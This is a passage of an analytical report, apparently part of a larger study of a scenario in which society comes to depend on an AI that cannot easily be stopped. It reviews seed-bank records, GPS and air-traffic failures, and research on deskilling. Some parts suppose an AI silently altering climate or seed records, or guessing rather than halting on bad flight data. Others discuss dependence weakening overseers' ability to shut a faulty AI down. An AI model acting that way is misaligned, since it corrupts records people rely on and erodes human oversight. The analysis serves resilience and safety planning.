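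The Svalbard Global Seed Vault stores duplicate seeds for genebanks. Norway opened it in 2008 inside a mountain on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, and NordGen, the Nordic countries' genebank, runs it day to day. Genebanks dry the duplicates, seal them in foil packets and send them in boxes, which staff store at −18°C. Storage is free, and depositors still own their seeds, which NordGen may not give to anyone else. Depositors must test their own original seeds from time to time and send fresh duplicates as the old ones age. The vault is therefore a backup that cannot supply breeders directly, and someone with full control of its computers would still have no right to the seeds.

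The Svalbard Global Seed Vault passed 1.4 million samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reported that 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 samples in October.

### Why a seed needs its record

Genebanks call each separately kept sample an accession and keep a record for each one. In *Document or Lose It*, Weise, Lohwasser and Oppermann (2020), who work at a large German genebank, describe what that record should contain. The basic part, the passport data, gives the accession number, the scientific name, the donor, and where and when the seed was collected. Other parts cover how the plant looks and performs, how many seeds are left and how well they germinate, where the packet is, and the legal terms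 on which the genebank may pass it on. Weise and colleagues compare a genebank without this information to a supermarket whose goods have no labels and where only a few people can remember what is on each shelf.

A curator who lost seed-bank records could recover some of them. Growing the seed would reveal the species and many traits, and genetic tests might match the sample to a duplicate elsewhere. The place and date of collection would be much harder to recover, and breeders often need them first. Someone looking for drought tolerance, for example, starts with plants from hot, dry places. As with an old temperature reading, nobody can repeat the original observation, and some traditional varieties in genebanks have probably disappeared from farmers' fields.

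A sample's value can also go unnoticed for decades. One peanut accession in the US collection was regrown to keep its seed alive but otherwise hardly used until tomato spotted wilt virus began to devastate peanut farms in the south-eastern United States in 1987. The accession turned out to be resistant, and researchers have since valued that resistance at more than $200 million a year. Losing its record in 1980 would have done no harm for some years, and breeders might never have discovered what they had lost.

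Weise and colleagues point out that the seeds have a backup at Svalbard but the information about them had no comparable backup. Genebanks usually send only the basic passport data with their duplicates, and sometimes not even that. If a genebank burned down, the list of who held its duplicates might burn too. Sealing a copy of the records in a vault would not solve the problem, because curators keep adding to them.

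Since then NordGen has put basic data in tiny print on nanofilm, a durable film, and attached strips of it to the boxes in the vault. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* records that every box deposited from 2008 to 2023 now has such a label. The labels hold far less than a full record, but they are a rare protection against alteration because no software can change them. The scenario's description of packets that bear only numbers is therefore out of date for most of Svalbard, though it may still fit some ordinary genebanks.

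NordGen also finds errors by looking in the boxes. A review in 2023 found that 12 samples in its database were not in the boxes, so staff removed their entries. When a box from India broke in transit in 2025, staff compared its contents with the depositor's list and found four samples missing. An AI that managed only the database could not have caught either problem.

### Genesys and the spread of errors

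Breeders can search the records of more than 500 genebanks at once through Genesys, an open online database. Crop Trust's *Secure, Standardized and Accessible Accession Passport Data Made Available Through Genesys* (2026) gives the example of a sunflower breeder in a dry region, who can find candidates within minutes by searching for seed from places with high temperatures and little rain. Genesys listed more than 4.4 million active accessions by December 2025, and 92.5% of them had updated records, according to Genesys' *Highlights of 2025*.

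Genesys is the closest thing to the single seed catalogue in the scenario, but it does not hold the only copy, since each genebank keeps its own records and sends them in. An error could still spread through it. If an AI tidied the place names in one genebank's database and mistakenly moved a collecting site from a dry valley to a wet one, the next update would carry the mistake into Genesys. Genebanks also send records with the seed they exchange, so the mistake would reach other genebanks too. Two databases could then agree because both had copied the same error.

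Genebanks have some ways to check their records. Genesys' *Accession passport data basics* asks curators to keep the identifiers that the source institute used, so that they can later compare their records with the institute's. A repository run by CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, holds scans of original reports from collecting trips, which CGIAR's *Crop collecting missions* describes as a basis for checking the databases. The scans help only with samples whose collectors' written reports survive. Comparing millions of records with handwritten reports would be a natural job for an AI, which is a reason to keep the scans where that AI cannot edit them.

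### ICARDA and genebanks in war

The Svalbard vault had its first real test during the war in Syria. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its main genebank at Tel Hadia, 33 kilometres south of Aleppo, with about 141,000 samples, including wheat, barley, lentil and chickpea from the region where people first farmed. Staff kept sending duplicates to Svalbard after war broke out in 2011, and the vault held 83% of the collection by the time they had to leave in 2014. Armed groups occupied the site, and ICARDA lost all access in September 2015.

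ICARDA then became the first institution to withdraw its seeds because it had lost the originals. It took out 38,073 samples in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and about 24,000 in 2019, and rebuilt the collection in Morocco and Lebanon. By April 2020 the two new genebanks together held slightly more samples than Tel Hadia had held before the war.

The rescue worked because what the staff needed was in different places. The duplicates were in Norway, the agreements that gave ICARDA a right to them did not depend on the Syrian site, and ICARDA still had databases that described the collection. Rebuilding still took years because a packet holds too few seeds to share, so ICARDA had to sow them and harvest new ones, at more than 30,000 samples a year. Some species needed cages with their own bumblebees to keep the varieties from crossing. In 2020, the people involved expected the work to continue until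 2030 or later. Replacing a large seed collection therefore takes around a decade, even with a good backup.

Other collections have fared worse. The war in Sudan destroyed the collection at the national genebank, which had gathered seed for more than 40 years, according to IPS, a news agency. Copies survive abroad, and Sudanese staff rescued seeds in 2024. NordGen dried and repacked 1,884 samples, which reached Svalbard the following February. *Conflicts threaten global crop diversity as seed banks are looted or destroyed*, The Daily Climate's summary of reporting by the journalist Fred Pearce, also names Yemen, Ukraine and Palestine. Ukraine has moved 51,000 samples to the west of the country, but only about 10% of its national collection is duplicated at Svalbard, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Україна передала зразки національної колекції насіння до Всесвітнього сховища на Шпіцбергені* reported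 in October 2026.

War caused these losses, and no AI was involved, but they show that recovery requires records as well as seeds. If ICARDA's records had existed only inside an AI that someone then switched off, the staff would have received their boxes from Norway and known little more than the basic data for each packet.

### What AI does in genebanks today

GRIN-Global is free software that genebanks use to manage their collections. In June 2026, the team behind its community edition, GGCE, described an AI agent for the software in *Introducing AI to collection management*. Staff can ask the agent how many samples from Kenya arrived in 2015, or have it summarise a sample's history and point out inconsistencies in the data. It can also translate database menu labels into other languages. One example question is whether the genebank can "rationalize" an accession, which usually means removing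 a duplicate. A curator who always followed the agent's advice would be letting it decide which seeds to keep. The developers tell users to review everything it produces.

The agent runs as a separate service, so stopping it would leave the database working. Each genebank chooses which language model to connect, including models that can run on its own computers, so one faulty model is less likely to affect every genebank that uses the software.

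Elsewhere, AI mainly helps people find and describe seeds. The Crop Trust offers an AI tool for searching Genesys. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines has used only about 5% of its collection in its own breeding, so it has trained a system to recognise rice samples from pictures of their seeds, according to CGIAR. The US Department of Agriculture plans a competition for tools that combine images, field notes and laboratory results to find useful traits, according to Seed World's *USDA Turns to AI to Unlock Germplasm Data* (July 2026).

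None of these tools holds the only copy of a collection's records or runs the Svalbard vault. *Scientific evolution and translational horizons of plant core germplasm* forecasts that AI will take on a larger role as a "digital curator" that detects misclassified plants by itself and predicts how long seeds will live.

Genebanks are also far from sharing one system. In 2020, Weise and colleagues asked national contacts in a European network how the genebanks in their countries managed data. Of the 30 who replied, 59% mentioned Excel spreadsheets and 34% paper, with many naming more than one method. The survey was small and is now old, but the Crop Trust's *Exploring What the Age of AI means for Genebanks* (2026) says that many institutions still rely on paper, and that many lack the money, equipment and skills to use AI on large data sets. These shortages give genebanks some protection from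 dependence on AI, but paper records can burn and spreadsheets can get lost.

### How far the scenario fits

An AI would not be the sole holder of climate data, because weather services, NOAA, ECMWF and others hold overlapping records, and volunteers copied much of what the US government took down. AI has its strongest position in forecasting, where it works on fresh data and physics-based models can still take over. An AI could more realistically do harm by altering the climate record, since AI can already fill gaps in it and could take over more of the data cleaning. It would become the record's only interpreter only if the people who understand the corrections left and nobody replaced them. NOAA lost about 600 staff in early 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI.

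The scenario is further from current practice for seed records than for climate records, but it could come about more easily. Today's AI tools mostly answer questions, and many genebanks barely have a digital catalogue. But fewer people keep backups of seed records than of temperature data, and some details may exist only in a genebank's own files. A small genebank that moved its paper catalogue into an AI system and threw away the paper could make that system the sole holder of its records within a year.

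Interruptions to climate records and seed banks cause harm slowly. Asheville was offline for a month, and ICARDA's collection was unavailable for longer, without causing a general emergency. This weakens the third premise of the five-step argument, reluctance to stop, because officials who face no immediate disaster have less reason to leave a faulty AI running. They would have a strong reason if stopping it meant losing the records for good, so it matters a great deal whether anyone else has a copy and can read it.

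Silent corruption of the records gives nobody a reason to keep the AI on, but it also gives no signal to turn it off, and the damage grows until someone notices the errors. A dam built for the wrong rainfall might stand for decades before a flood exposed the mistake. The delay would be much shorter for satellite navigation, because the data that receivers need go out of date within hours.

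## Navigation data: a service that cannot pause

If the operators of a satellite navigation system lost all their current data, they could replace them within hours by tracking the satellites again, whereas nobody can retake an old temperature reading. But ships, aircraft and telephone networks use the data continuously, so an interruption can do harm within minutes or hours. A spare copy would soon be out of date, so the service needs a backup system that can keep it running until the operators have new data.

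### How satellites give position and time

The US Global Positioning System (GPS) is the most widely used satellite navigation system. Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work in much the same way, and engineers call all of them global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS. GPS has more than 30 satellites about 20,000 kilometres up, each with four atomic clocks. Every satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the exact time of sending.

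A receiver subtracts the time of sending from the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, which gives its distance from the satellite. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so the result contains an error:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × error of the receiver's clock

The true distance depends on the receiver's latitude, longitude and altitude. Each satellite therefore supplies one equation with four unknowns, counting the clock error, and a receiver with signals from four satellites can solve for both its position and the exact time. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the accuracy of the basic service at about 8 metres 95% of the time.

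Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so small timing errors cause large errors in position. GPS satellites' clocks drift, and the pull of the Moon and Sun disturbs their orbits. Monitoring stations around the world track the satellites and send their measurements to a master control station in Colorado, which estimates each satellite's orbit and clock error with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that corrects a prediction with noisy measurements. Operators then upload predictions to each satellite, typically once a day. According to Penn State's course page *The Control Segment*, the orbit and clock data in the broadcast change every two hours. If the uploads stopped, the satellites would go on broadcasting, but their predictions would become less accurate each day.

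The uploads also include the difference between GPS's internal time and Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's civil time standard. Receivers do not need this figure to find their position, but many clocks on the ground depend on it. Neighbouring mobile phone masts often share a frequency by taking turns to send and receive, which works only if their clocks agree to within a few microseconds. Grid engineers compare voltages measured at the same instant hundreds of kilometres apart to see whether the network is becoming unstable. European rules require trading firms to timestamp transactions against UTC so regulators can tell which came first.

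A GPS receiver gives all these users time nearly as accurate as an atomic clock's for the price of an antenna. O'Connor and colleagues found that some industries adopted GPS because it was simple, convenient and available everywhere, even though they did not need its precision.

### Two failures on the ground

In January 2016 the US Air Force, which then ran GPS, took the oldest satellite out of service. The ground software began sending other satellites a wrong figure for the difference between GPS time and UTC. The error was 13 microseconds, according to an Air Force statement reproduced by Chronos Technology (2016), a British timing company. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* (Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues) traces the wrong broadcasts satellite by satellite. The first went out late on 25 January, 15 of the 30 satellites sent the wrong figure, and the last of them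 returned to normal nearly 14 hours after the problem began.

Positioning did not suffer, because receivers calculate it from GPS's internal time, but many clocks showed the wrong time. Yao, Lombardi and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks*, put the number at many thousands. NIST examined about 80 receivers and found only about 10 unaffected. The faulty data carried a reference date in May 2014, so any receiver that followed the published specification would have rejected them as out of date.

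The mistake resembles the silent alteration of an archive, except that independent clocks revealed it the same night. NIST's monitoring equipment sent its staff text-message alarms, and other users complained. Even so, the Air Force took more than eight hours after the first bad broadcast to confirm the problem. Operators then uploaded correct data to all 15 satellites in about an hour and a half, eight times their normal rate. The repair was quick because the right figure was easy to calculate and the people who knew how were on duty.

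Galileo's failure lasted longer. From 10 to 17 July 2019, its ground control could not produce valid navigation messages. An equipment malfunction had affected the calculation of time and orbit predictions, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Initial Services have now been restored*. Galileo has two control centres that can normally stand in for each other, but the European Commission told Gutierrez, in *Brussels View*, that the incident happened during an upgrade, when this backup was not available. De Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’* reports that an inquiry blamed faulty installation and the mishandling of equipment installed temporarily for the upgrade.

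Galileo's week-long outage in July 2019 did little harm. Receivers that could also use GPS or other systems kept working, and only those that relied on Galileo alone lost their position, according to AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* (2019). Galileo was still in an early phase and had few dedicated users. Bert Hubert's *The July Galileo Outage* points out that Galileo's performance targets allowed up to 6.9 days of outage in any 30. The case shows that a second system can limit the harm when it has separate satellites, separate ground control and enough capacity for everybody. If GPS had failed instead, many older receivers could not have switched to Galileo.

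### Jamming and spoofing in 2025 and 2026

Signal interference is far more common than failure on the ground. GPS signals are so weak when they reach the Earth that a modest transmitter can jam them, or drown them out. Spoofing means broadcasting false signals that a receiver treats as real, so it reports the wrong place or time.

About 900 flights a day encounter interference, according to the founder of a tracking site quoted in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). Airlines' reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. Jauns.lv's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā pērn pieaudzis par 55,6%* reports that Latvia's air traffic service counted 26 disruptions in 2022, the year Russia launched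 its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 1,276 in 2025. The rise has not been steady. Latvia had only 48 disruptions in December 2025, down from 292 a year earlier.

In September 2025, jamming during a Russian military exercise prevented a Widerøe flight from landing in low cloud at Vardø, in the far north-east of Norway. Undark's *GPS Is Vulnerable. New Technology May Be Required* (2025) reports that the plane flew on to another town. On 9 November 2026, jamming affected aircraft over the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. Seven flights approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost reliable satellite navigation and landed safely using other systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). That article reports that about fifty aircraft were affected, while an analyst cited in UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about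 80 aircraft* (2026) counted about eighty.

These incidents were small, unplanned tests of aviation's fallbacks, which have mostly worked. *Flying blind* (2024), by the British consultancy London Economics, compared flights during GPS disruptions at two major US airports with flights in ordinary weeks, and found that delays, diversions and cancellations were no worse than usual.

Spoofing causes more trouble than a plain loss of signal because false data spread from the GPS receiver to the aircraft's clocks, map display and ground-proximity alarm. Pilots told Hunt that they get "pull up" warnings when flying at a safe height. Some crews switch the alarm off. Ron Hay, who leads an international pilots' federation, fears that pilots will stop trusting the warnings. A flight can therefore lose some of its protection even if it arrives on time.

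Ships have fewer alternatives. In August 2026 the cargo ship *Saturn* lost GPS for about 24 hours between Gdańsk and the Swedish island of Gotland, according to Antena 3's *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (2026). Gaur (2026) reports in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* that the Middle East crisis early in the year brought the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record.

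A jammer in orbit could cover a continent, while ground transmitters have limited range. SoylentNews' *Mystery of GPS interference across Europe raises questions about Russian motives* (2026) describes research that found bursts of interference across Europe on 75 days between January 2019 and April 2026. Each burst lasted under 10 seconds, and the researchers traced them to Russian satellites. Specialists disagree about whether the bursts were weapon tests or short messages.

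### What an outage would cost

Nobody has experienced a long failure of all the satellite systems at once, so the published costs are estimates. O'Connor and colleagues estimated that a 30-day GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. The loss could be up to 50% higher during planting in April and May, because farmers steer their machinery by GPS. The US Department of Commerce chose the 30 days, and O'Connor and colleagues thought an outage that long unlikely. Their estimate is higher because they assumed that other countries' systems would fail at the same time. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for a backup to GPS, notes that they left out defence and covered only ten commercial sectors, which lowers the figure.

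*The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023), a London Economics study for the British government, estimated that a sudden loss of satellite navigation across the whole country would cost £1.42 billion over 24 hours and £7.64 billion over seven days. The seven-day duration comes from the government's method for planning against a reasonable worst case. Flytkjær and Sabri expect real disruptions to be smaller and shorter.

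| Sector | Yearly benefit of GNSS (£ million) | Loss in a 7-day outage (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | 5,805 | 3,534 |
| Road | 5,674 | 1,660 |
| Maritime | 568 | 1,500 |
| Agriculture | 524 | 224 |
| Aviation | 188 | 4 |
| Rail | 20 | 140 |
| Finance | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 842 | 583 |

Finance loses nothing because stock exchanges and fast traders own clocks that keep good time for more than a week without a signal. Aviation loses little because aircraft have other ways to navigate. Ports lose £1.3 billion, most of the maritime figure, because automatic cranes stop and have no substitute. The most dependent sectors are therefore not always those with the most advanced technology.

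The two columns measure different things. Flytkjær and Sabri compared the benefit with a world that had never adopted satellite navigation, and the loss with a world that relies on it and suddenly has to do without. Seven days of benefit are worth about £260 million, but a seven-day outage costs about 29 times as much, which shows how much users depend on the service. The comparison is rough because they did not value every use for both the benefit and the loss.

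O'Connor and colleagues found that GPS brought American shipping almost no extra economic benefit, because an older radio system called Loran would have served it well enough. A GPS outage would still hurt the industry badly, because the government has switched Loran off.

The British figures also show that entrenchment is not inevitable. An earlier London Economics study, from 2017, put the loss from a five-day outage at £5.2 billion. The new estimate is higher mostly because it assumes a longer outage. Wider use of satellite navigation added about £1,174 million, but investment in better backup clocks and more resilient devices cut £1,171 million, offsetting the growth in use almost exactly.

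### The flight plan that stopped the UK's air traffic

The failure of 28 August 2023 is the best-documented example of people taking over from a navigation system at short notice. The fault was in software at NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, and the satellites were working normally. This account follows the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

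An airline files a flight plan that lists the waypoints along the route, each with a short code. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, converts the plan to a standard format and adds more waypoints. Software at NATS then finds where the flight enters and leaves British airspace and passes that part of the route to the controllers.

One plan that morning was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software found the entry point to British airspace, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that Eurocontrol had added. The third was DVL, for Deauville in France. The original plan also included DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software could not tell them apart, so it calculated that the flight would leave British airspace long before entering it. It then shut itself down, as its designers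 intended, to avoid sending bad data to controllers.

The backup took over and received the same plan. It ran the same software, reached the same contradiction and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan had first arrived. NATS had put the backup in a separate room with its own power supply to protect against a hardware fault. The system had handled more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination. NATS's specification had covered duplicate codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed part of the logic when it wrote the program.

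Staff could still type in flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour. The software typically handled 700 to 800 an hour in busy periods and about 900 at the peak. The fallback capacity, the share of normal service that the fallback can deliver, was therefore 60/800, or 7.5%, in busy periods and under 7% at the peak.

Controllers already had four hours of flight data stored, but the data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff used most of their manual capacity to keep up with flights already in the air. Flight restrictions began at 11:00 with a limit of 360 flights an hour, which had fallen to 30 by 13:00. The limits applied to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, since nobody could hold back aircraft already on their way.

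NATS took hours to find the cause. The engineer with the right expertise was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. Each time engineers reconnected the system, a message queue sent it the same flight plan and it shut down again. They called the manufacturer after more than four hours, and its engineers found the cause in about 30 minutes. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

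Nobody reported a safety incident. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, of whom about 300,000 had their flights cancelled and 95,000 waited more than three hours. Some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend, so restoring full service took much longer for passengers than for the computers. The review panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

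NATS estimated that raising its manual capacity to about 80% of the automatic rate would take some 200 extra staff for the busiest seven months of the year, at £10.75 million annually. The staff would roughly cover their cost if a failure like this one happened every seven to nine years and they could prevent all of the loss. NATS argued that so much typing would also produce more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that a full manual fallback was not justified, but asked NATS to look for something in between. In air traffic, then, a reasonable operator may knowingly keep a fallback that can carry less than a tenth of the service. The panel also heard that the staff who understand the old system will have retired by 2030, the year its much-delayed replacement is due.

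### Fallbacks that remain and fallbacks that have gone

Airliners carry inertial navigation systems, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. Nobody can jam them, but their errors accumulate, typically by about a nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) for each hour of flight. They are accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for finding a runway in cloud. Ground radio beacons let pilots correct the drift, and many runways have an instrument landing system that guides aircraft down by radio. The US aviation regulator has closed some of its older beacons but keeps a minimum network so an aircraft without GPS can still reach an airport.

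Loran did a similar job for ships. Its receivers compared the arrival times of powerful signals from masts on land, which are much harder to jam than signals from space. The United States switched it off in 2010, and most European stations closed at the end of 2015. An improved version, eLoran, also provides accurate time, and the GPS error of January 2016 did not affect it. London Economics estimated in 2017 that reviving the British service with three masts would cost about £50 million over 15 years, according to the RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017). Flytkjær and Sabri's figure for a 24-hour outage works out at about £59 million an hour. Reviving eLoran would not prevent all of that loss, because phones and most vehicles have no receiver for it.

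Backups like this cost much less than an outage, but much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. *Resilient Time Dissemination*, a London Economics study of backup time sources, found signs that the organisations that need a backup do not have enough financial reason to buy one. Governments could pay instead, but the sums have been small. Undark reports that the US Department of Transportation awarded $5 million in October 2025 to five companies working on complements to GPS, whereas modernising GPS itself has cost at least $22 billion.

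Older navigation methods survive to varying degrees, though they would not help a port whose cranes had stopped. A navigator with a sextant, an accurate clock and a clear sky can fix a ship's position to within a few kilometres, and the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015 after years without it. The US government has stopped producing its traditional paper sea charts, but mariners can print their own from its digital data.

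### What AI does in navigation today

Conventional software and human operators ran the systems that failed in 2016, 2019 and 2023. AI is used more to apply navigation data than to produce it. Google Maps uses machine learning to predict traffic and travel times, which influences the routes of many drivers at once. In air traffic control, NATS and the Alan Turing Institute have trained AI agents to direct aircraft in a simulation of English airspace.

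AI can also be a fallback for satellite navigation. A drone with a camera can compare the ground below with a stored map to work out where it is. Gaur reports that armed forces are building AI into drones so that the drones can navigate and choose targets without a radio link. A force that did this would depend less on satellites and more on the AI.

### Whether GPS is a counterexample

GPS has been fully operational since 1995 and much of the world depends on it, yet the US government still controls it. Its operators can move satellites, replace one with a spare and correct the broadcast. Until 2000 the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate through a feature called Selective Availability, which Penn State lists among the controllers' powers. A critic could therefore argue that three decades of dependence have not weakened the operator's control, and that an AI in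 the same role would be one more piece of useful infrastructure.

The critic is right that people depend on GPS, as they do on the electricity grid, without having lost control of it, since its operators corrected the service in 2016 while it was running. Other governments, however, depend on GPS without controlling it, which is largely why Europe built Galileo. The United States also gave up some of its own power over GPS in 2007, when it decided to buy new satellites without Selective Availability, the feature it had used to degrade the civilian signal, partly to reassure users that it would not do so again.

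If an AI ran the ground control of GPS, people would still have good ways to catch its mistakes. Receivers at known locations would show the wrong position, and outside clocks would disagree with the broadcast, as they did in 2016. Scientists already calculate the satellites' orbits from their own tracking stations, so they could supply replacement data. Getting those data to the satellites without the AI would be harder, because people would need the authority, the codes, the antennas and a crew that had practised the upload.

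Air traffic control would be a harder case. Instruments can measure a satellite's position but not which of two aircraft should land first, so an AI's poor decisions would be harder to recognise. If its backup were a copy of the same model, both would probably fail on the same input, as NATS's two systems did. When a flight plan made no sense, NATS's software stopped and raised an alarm. An AI might instead have guessed at the exit point, which might have kept the airports open that day or given controllers a false route that they discovered only when the aircraft turned the other way.

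## How dependence grows without anyone choosing it

NATS kept a manual fallback that could carry less than a tenth of its traffic because a larger one cost too much, and the review panel agreed. A society could come to depend on an AI through many sensible decisions like this one, without anyone deciding that it should. The AI does the job better than the old method, so operators use the old method less. The people who knew it forget it, retire or move to other work. Suppliers and neighbouring systems adjust to the way the AI works, and organisations that hold back from using it lose ground to those that adopt it.

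### Why a more reliable system weakens the case for a fallback

An operator who keeps a fallback is paying for insurance. Counting only money, it is worth keeping when

yearly chance of a failure × loss the fallback would prevent > yearly cost of the fallback

By that test, the extra staff at NATS would roughly cover their cost if a failure like the one in 2023 happened every seven to nine years. If a better system failed once in thirty years, the expected loss would drop to about £3 million a year, less than a third of what the staff would cost, and hiring them would look like waste. The arithmetic would be correct, but the loss from a failure grows as people forget how to do the work. A fallback that was not worth its cost in the first year might be worth it in the fifteenth, when there was no one left to hire for it.

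Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for a rare event for much more than half an hour. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something unusual has just happened, but the operator's skill has faded from lack of practice. The first generation of supervisors can draw on their experience of doing the work by hand, which their successors lack.

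She also pointed out that an operator cannot properly check a computer that uses more information and makes better decisions than a person could. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. She suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly each shift or practise on simulators, though nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Infrastructure operators have few chances to follow this advice. *SoK*, a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), lists continuous operation and limited testing windows among their constraints.

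Bainbridge argued from psychology and examples, and her paper does not show that automation makes accidents more common. Flying has become much safer since 1983, while cockpits have become more automated. Her argument is about how well people cope on the rare occasions when automation stops, which researchers have only recently begun to measure for AI.

### The colonoscopy studies

During a colonoscopy a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

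Four Polish centres introduced AI software that helps doctors find adenomas during colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it for only some examinations, depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) compared unassisted examinations from the three months before with those from the three months after. Zhou gives the details in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

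A before-and-after comparison cannot show what the same doctors would have found in the later months if they had never had the software. The season changed, and perhaps the patients did too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the study covered only one country and two short periods. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. However, one known difference between the groups should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas and the share of women fell from 62% to 55%.

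*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two secondary results did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill would probably have lowered them. This is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about a fifth, which is close to the proportional fall in the detection rate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did stay level, but they were found in so few examinations that the study could have missed a sizeable change.

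*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines what a better study would measure. Its "skilling effect" at time t is

λₜ = quality of unassisted decisions after repeated AI assistance − quality of unassisted decisions had there never been any assistance

A negative value means that people have lost skill. The Polish study measured the first quantity and used the doctors' earlier performance as a stand-in for the second.

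A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

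| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. The trial had weaknesses, since the phases always came in the same order, the inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill because of a tool they barely rely on.

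The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If the skill does return with practice, losing it would not make a system permanently harder to remove. That would be less reassuring in an emergency, because an AI that fails without warning leaves staff who were relying on it the day before, more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones.

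### Fractions, code and cockpits

Random assignment removes most of the doubt about cause, but the tasks are less realistic. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of them, against 74% for those who had worked alone, and skipped nearly twice as many. The AI group had probably kept more weak participants, because the assistant had helped them pass the entry condition, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the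 difference in skipping no longer was.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems when they later worked alone. The 27% who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so the gap could reflect differences between the people in each group. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and correct answers earned no extra pay. It is unknown whether such effects build up over years or fade by the next day.

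Programmers show a similar pattern, at least while they are learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with an AI assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially when they used the assistant passively. They were not significantly faster. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. The AI group scored 89% on the coding tasks and the others 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, against 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line. Someone repairing a system when the AI is unavailable needs to know what is in it, though a programmer can also reread the code.

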